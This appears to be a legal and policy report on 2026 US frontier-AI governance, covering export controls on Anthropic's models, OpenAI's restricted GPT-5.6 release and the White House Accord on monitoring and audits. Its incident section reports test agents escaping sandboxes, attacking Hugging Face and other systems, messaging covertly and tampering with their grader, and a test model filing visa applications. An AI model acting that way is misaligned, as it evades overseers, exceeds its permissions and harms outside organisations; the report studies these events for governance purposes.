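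The government couldn't easily avoid the problem by using the sanctions law, IEEPA. The Treasury Department has used IEEPA to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it may cover services better than export law does. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from IEEPA, and Legion argues that Fable's output qualifies. Anthropic might also point to an export exemption for widely distributed software, but that would be awkward because its best argument about access is that customers never receive the software.

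Under the major questions doctrine, a court might also ask whether Congress clearly authorized Commerce to decide which AI models can be on the market, a decision of great economic importance. Officials would answer that Congress deliberately gave the president broad power over exports for national security, and that judges should be slow to narrow it. The Supreme Court's tariff decision in February 2026 weakens that answer, since the Court refused to find power to impose tariffs in a broadly worded emergency statute. The doctrine would be most useful against a permanent system covering every frontier model, because a temporary restriction on one company looks more like ordinary export enforcement.

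Courts have not settled whether a model, its weights or its answers count as speech under the First Amendment. If they do, a license requirement could be a prior restraint, which is a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Under the Supreme Court's film censorship decisions, a permit system for speech needs clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Lutnick's letter provided none of these. The government would reply that it was restricting what a tool can do to computer networks, regardless of any message. That argument is convincing for working attack code but less so for a ban that also covered poetry and tax advice. Research papers have much stronger protection, so requiring a license to publish AI research would be harder to defend than requiring one to release a product.

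Anthropic could also claim retaliation, as it did successfully in San Francisco over its contract dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter in a post about having thrown the company out of his building. But a business partner of Anthropic's raised the concern, and the government soon asked OpenAI, with which it had no dispute, to limit a release too. Those facts make a purely vindictive motive less likely, though officials may still have treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have treated another developer.

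Constitutional due process generally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes away someone's property or liberty. A developer would first have to show that it had a right to release its model, and it might fail because no statute grants one. In an emergency, courts allow the government to act first and hold the hearing afterward. Commerce would have a good defense for a few days' delay but a weaker one for an open-ended ban.

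A developer may never get a court ruling on these questions. A lawsuit can take months, and frontier models lose much of their commercial value within a year, so a company usually does better by negotiating.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the same day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a "small group of trusted partners". OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the model to the government beforehand and that officials had asked for the limited release. It also told the government about the partners' participation.

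OpenAI considered Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, its best model yet at hacking. On ExploitBench, a browser-attack test that CAISI also uses, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs but didn't build a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level in its safety framework.

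OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers for GPT-5.6 case by case, according to reporting by The Information cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The White House's cyber policy and science offices had reportedly raised concerns. The June order had called for a voluntary review, which officials had not finished designing. Quartz (2026) observed that a government-curated list of customers went beyond what the order called for.

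OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, and others. It accepted the process this time as the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI evidently thought that launching without the government's support could lead to a longer delay, and the Anthropic letter was only two weeks old.

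The wider release came 13 days later, on July 9. An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions, and that the administration had given the company the "green light" following tests by CAISI. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

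The official was right that the law did not require OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI released the model only after officials had finished testing it and the meetings had ended. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman praised the government's technical abilities and said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. If those changes answered officials' concerns, the government influenced the product as well as the choice of its first customers.

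### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions from the news agency AFP, whose report appears in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

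The companies answered indirectly in a joint statement on December 5. They said each had found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, but that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and were consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not announce a pause, and argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". AFP took this to mean that the work was continuing.

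If the report is accurate, the NSA wanted to step in at an earlier stage, by stopping research that might produce dangerous knowledge. In June, Lutnick had restricted finished models and OpenAI had delayed a finished product. The NSA has good reason to worry, because a method of breaking a widely used code can work against everyone who hasn't replaced it. But defenders also need to know which codes are weak, and American security agencies were calling for faster upgrades that same week.

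The NSA is not publicly known to have cited a statute or threatened a penalty. An order to stop the research or keep its results unpublished would raise harder free-speech questions than a product restriction. The companies' answer shows that a developer can still decline part of a government request, at least when it cooperates on the rest and has not received an export-control letter.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

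Critics on both the left and the right say the United States now has de facto licensing, in which developers need government approval to release a model although no law requires it. The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls the administration's unpublished review framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the right, says the June order created an involuntary preapproval regime.

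The best evidence for this view is Kessler's testimony. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next frontier developer come forward, Kessler replied that any developer tempted to skip the route in the June order now understands that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. His answer makes the review look much less voluntary. Lutnick was similarly direct in September, saying the administration trusted Anthropic again because "they've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

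The claim goes too far if it means that every frontier model needs approval. The government has used an export-control letter against one developer's models, which were already on sale. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the same week as GPT-5.6, with no reported government hold. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that nobody can contain an open-weight model's distribution once its weights are public. Officials can therefore interfere most easily with closed models, whose developers can watch for misuse and cut off customers themselves.

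In effect, the administration can veto some models when it chooses. Developers whose models are especially good at hacking have reason to seek its agreement in advance, while others can probably ignore the veto. For a company near the frontier, this may feel much like needing a license, but without most of the benefits of holding one.

| | An ordinary licensing system | The June 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
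| Who must apply | Everyone in a category set by law | Anthropic, by letter; OpenAI, by request |
| Test for approval | Published in advance | None published |
| Time limit | Usually set by rule | None; the restrictions lasted 19 and 13 days |
| Reasons | Given in writing | A brief reference to military intelligence for Anthropic; none published for OpenAI |
| Challenge | A formal appeal | Private negotiation |
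| After approval | Limits on when officials can withdraw it | Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms |

In Anthropic's case, the June 12 letter created a formal license requirement, with instructions for applying. But the company got its models back through later letters from Lutnick, who first exempted some users and then lifted the requirement.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says private companies shouldn't decide alone which risks society bears, but calls the export controls "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after the release, with no agreed threshold. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside testers find unacceptably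 dangerous, with protection against political favoritism. Rozenshtein thinks the letter shows why Congress should define such a power if it wants the government to have one.

One argument for the government's approach is speed. Writing a rule takes months, and a model that could disable hospitals or power grids would do its damage before then. Commerce had a tool that worked within hours, and it lifted the restriction in less than three weeks. Just Security notes that one-off letters may be all Commerce has unless the administration is willing to consider wider safety rules. Kessler showed little interest in those, telling the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

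Unpredictable restrictions can harm security too. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3 that customers who might lose an American model overnight will plan around that risk and may choose Chinese models. They also noted, in Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), that a blacklisted Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June 12 letter. The timing doesn't prove that the June 12 letter caused the rise, but a hospital or bank choosing a model for several years has good reason to care about sudden withdrawals.

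The senators asked for public standards, notice, a chance to present technical evidence and a way to appeal. They also asked for the legal basis for any model changes that officials had demanded under threat of export controls. The FRONTIER Act would meet some of these requests by letting a developer contest a suspension at a hearing and then in court.

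## The September 2026 White House accord with six companies

In June 2026, the Trump administration used an export-control letter and a private request to influence when two companies could offer their models. It returned to voluntary commitments on September 29, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor what its models do, have both its own staff and an outsider check the monitoring, and report the results to independent directors. The document has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

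### Escaped agents, resignations and an election

The most serious incident behind the Accord occurred at OpenAI in July. The company was running a suite of tests called ExploitGym when about 1,200 AI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 95 percent of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on its next model, Astra.

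Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident, as Mascellino noted. OpenAI agents also targeted an Australian government website. On September 26, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. On September 29, the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

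Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, partly because he thought the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down until safety research could catch up. He thought AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

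Trump had dismissed such fears as "a hoax" and rebuked Amodei on social media for the slowdown proposal. But the midterm elections were weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who wanted stricter limits on AI. Trump had dinner with Amodei on September 27 and hosted a lunch for nearly two dozen technology executives two days later.

### Who signed

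Six of the guests signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was presenting new products at a company event that day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su, and Palantir's Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar also attended without signing.

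Only six companies signed, but they include the developers of the strongest American models, so the absence of others matters less than it might seem. Microsoft's absence is still surprising, since it made the 2023 voluntary commitments and agreed in May 2026 to let the government test its models. The Accord's opening lines refer to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but it commits only the companies that signed it.

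### The four layers in practice

The first layer is internal controls. Companies agree to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models (what they can do and whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas like hacking and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A developer that takes this seriously would test for dangerous abilities at intervals during training, cut its test environments off from the internet or monitor everything that leaves them, and keep someone on duty to respond to alerts.

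This layer covers models that a developer never plans to release, unlike the 2023 promises on testing and the review in Trump's June order. It therefore probably applies to experimental agents like OpenAI's. None of the four layers mentions protecting model weights from theft, which was a weak point under the 2023 promises.

In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. The team might stage an escape to see whether the alarm goes off. The Accord tells companies to "empower" the team but does not specify its powers, such as whether it could halt a training run. It also does not require the team to be separate from the engineers who built the controls. If The New York Times is right, people inside OpenAI had already seen the danger and could not get executives to act on it, and another team of employees could meet the same response.

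The third layer is an independent "external auditor or evaluator". An auditor mostly examines records and procedures, while an evaluator tests the models. Amodei had proposed in his September essay that evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, should have continuing access to a developer's systems and training, much as an employee would. The Accord doesn't specify how much access an outsider gets. The review also covers only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so an auditor could truthfully report that a company's weak controls work as the company designed them. To judge them inadequate, the auditor would need a standard set by someone other than the company.

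The last layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. Auditors can therefore reach directors without going through the chief executive. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* considers this access potentially significant because a company may have enormous financial reasons to launch a model with known problems.

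It is unclear how independent the directors will be. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who resist him. OpenAI set up a board committee on safety and security in 2024, two years before its agents attacked Hugging Face. This suggests that a committee does little good if it never hears about problems or can't make management respond to them.

### What the Accord leaves out

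The Accord leaves out much of what makes an audit trustworthy. According to The National Law Review, it contains no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no audit method and no duty for auditors to publish their findings. The government does not choose or approve the auditors, no agency supervises compliance, and there are no penalties. The public may therefore have to take a company's word that it passed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that there is no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

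The accord does not give anyone the power to stop a release. A board committee could learn that a model sometimes breaks into outside systems, order more work on the problem, and let the launch go ahead before that work is finished. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further in Seoul in 2024, agreeing to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough.

### The December milestones

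The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when administration officials met the six companies and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
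| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than the Accord's general language. For example, they can check whether a company has an auditor on January 1. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they will start a month before the companies must have standards for them to check. Each company also sets its own standards. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the day the standards are due, and a review that early may establish little more than whether the documents exist.

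In its statement, the White House described the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", according to CNA (2026). That could mean watching the models continuously, which is a bigger job than the Accord's assessment of whether controls work. A company that wants to spend as little as possible could hire a firm to review its procedures once a year and argue that it agreed to nothing more.

### The Super Intelligence Force

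Most of the officials at the December meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on October 4 to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) names the other three leaders as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the Accord.

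The Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It must also consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, in that time. At its first meeting, it also asked the president's science advisers for a report covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last topic puts loss of control on the administration's agenda, four months after the June order left it out. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

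The first incident the Force dealt with involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, as Stan reported in October. In response, the Force's leaders warned every AI company against "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. California's frontier law requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state, but no federal statute requires developers to give the federal government these warnings, so they may have only political reasons to do so.

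Developers have reason to hesitate before reporting their own failures to this group. Michael wrote the memo that justified the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, and Ferguson's agency is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Force also plans a committee, including the Justice Department and the FTC, to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. Aviation regulators addressed the same problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A similar promise from the Force would probably bring in more reports than a warning does.

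On November 4, Michael said the Force would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI labs "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The Force does not appear to have published the list by early December. The list could help developers if it shows which powers officials are prepared to use against a dangerous model, since Anthropic learned about one of them from a letter on a Friday evening. Michael also wanted Americans to feel confident in the companies, because he saw the alternative as "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry".

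Two other measures from the same weeks require little of developers. One of them, Executive Order 14434, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language and places no obligations on private companies. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that if Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition than the existing one for AI, it could change which products some federal laws cover.

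The other is the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over the team set up to sue states. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, and The National Law Review expects this to slow some cases. The task force will also write guidance on judging companies' compliance measures, so the quality of a developer's internal controls could affect how prosecutors treat the developer.

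### How a "morally binding" promise could gain legal force

Nobody can sue a company merely for breaking the Accord, but lawyers could use it in cases brought under other laws. Arnold & Porter warns that these could include cases against companies that never signed.

An injured person could sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what others in the same industry do. Suppose an escaped agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and the agent's developer had no outside auditor. The hospital's lawyers could point out that six leading companies had called these controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and said that every frontier developer should have them.

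However, following industry practice is only evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply them either, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that had completed all four layers could therefore still lose a lawsuit. It could show the jury its audit report, and a lenient audit might persuade jurors almost as much as a strict one.

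The hospital would also have to show that an auditor would probably have found the flaw. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are a common result of hacking. The Accord would help a plaintiff most if someone was physically hurt and the developer had skipped a layer altogether.

Investors and regulators could also turn to securities law. Arnold & Porter notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a public company's departure from its commitments amounted to a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor. A company that told shareholders in January that it had an independent auditor when it had none would clearly risk enforcement. One that sincerely planned to hire an auditor but missed the deadline would be much safer, because failing to keep a promise does not by itself make the promise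 a false statement. The issue is current for Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus for a share sale warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That general warning would not excuse a false statement about a particular safeguard.

Consumer law works similarly. The FTC would find the December milestones easier to enforce than the vague promises of 2023, because whether a company has hired an auditor is a fairly simple question of fact. The agency would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Its chairman helped settle the terms, which could make him keener to enforce them or more reluctant to admit that the arrangement had failed. State attorneys general could bring such cases without the FTC.

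The Accord could also become binding through contracts. A bank or a federal agency might copy the four layers into its terms for buying a model, and could then claim damages or cancel the contract if the developer did not meet them. Insurers might ask about the four layers before covering a developer. These private requirements could come before any court ruling, and could apply to small companies that build products on someone else's model.

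Finally, Congress could turn the promises into law. The Accord concedes that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and The National Law Review suggests that the Accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as a commitment. Lawmakers could then add what is missing, such as standards for auditors' independence and rules on who sees the results. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois audit law already cover much of this, and in October California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. The companies have publicly called audits critical, so they would find it awkward to argue that requiring them is too burdensome.

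### Rivals setting standards together

The companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards creates a legal risk, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreeing on how to test whether an agent can escape a sandbox is unlikely to be a problem, but agreeing to delay new models looks much more like a cartel limiting what it sells, even if the companies have good intentions.

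A lawsuit over the second kind of agreement was already in court when the Accord was signed. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They argue that the companies formed an illegal pact on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed to do something, and four executives endorsing an idea on the same day is weak evidence of that. Regular private meetings could give future plaintiffs more evidence.

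Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman didn't think the companies needed to wait for one. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

Current and former antitrust officials mostly side with Altman on this point. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Ferguson was more suspicious of the companies' motives, and said that asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

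A 2014 policy from the FTC and the Justice Department is a rough guide to what the Accord's signatories can share. The agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of a particular attack, but distinguished this from sharing prices, output or business plans. By analogy, the signatories could tell one another about a new jailbreak or a flaw in a common testing tool. The policy offers much less support for coordinating when to release a model or how fast to develop the next one.

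The companies could reduce their antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it expects to challenge a proposed plan. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also partially protects some joint research and standard-setting, though Holland & Knight does not think it is enough for agreements on pace. Trump's signature offers little protection, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that had fixed prices that informal approval from federal officials did not make such an agreement legal.

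The Accord could also harm competitors excluded from its meetings. Six rich companies could agree on tests that smaller developers can't afford, and customers or insurers might then insist on those tests. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected before the Accord that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules. Opening the meetings to smaller developers and publishing the standards would address much of this complaint.

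Antitrust law therefore makes a shared rule on when to hold back a model the hardest thing for the companies to agree on, and the lack of such a rule is the Accord's most obvious gap. Congress could impose one on all of them without raising an antitrust problem.

### The case for the Accord and the case against it

Zuckerberg called the Accord a "significant positive step" that should make people more confident in the technology. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also calls it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but cautions that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. The Accord's defenders can argue that the companies know far more about their systems than any regulator does, and that a duty to have working controls will stay useful longer than a detailed list of safeguards. The approach is also fast, since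 the companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas a federal rule often takes more than a year.

The Accord is also a change for this administration. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Officials distrusted many of the groups that conduct them because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI down. Trump has now signed a document that recommends outside assessment to every frontier developer. But several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to using independent evaluators, so the Accord may not change much for them.

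Critics see the Accord as letting companies assess themselves. Trump described it in similar terms when he told reporters that "they're going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. This overstates the scrutiny, because the Accord gives no company the right to inspect another. Each company hires and pays its own auditor. A few days before the signing, the law professor Zephyr Teachout complained in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the industry's proposals all "untether AI regulation from the law".

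The critics are right that the Accord does least in the most important case, when a company knows about a danger and wants to go ahead anyway. Two of its four layers depend on employees, and the reported warnings at OpenAI suggest that executives can easily ignore employees' concerns. The outside auditors could make a difference if they get real access and can report their findings to someone other than their client. Otherwise, the Accord may mostly improve documentation at companies that were already trying to manage the risks.

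Attendees at the White House lunch disagreed about what should come next. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and he credited Trump.
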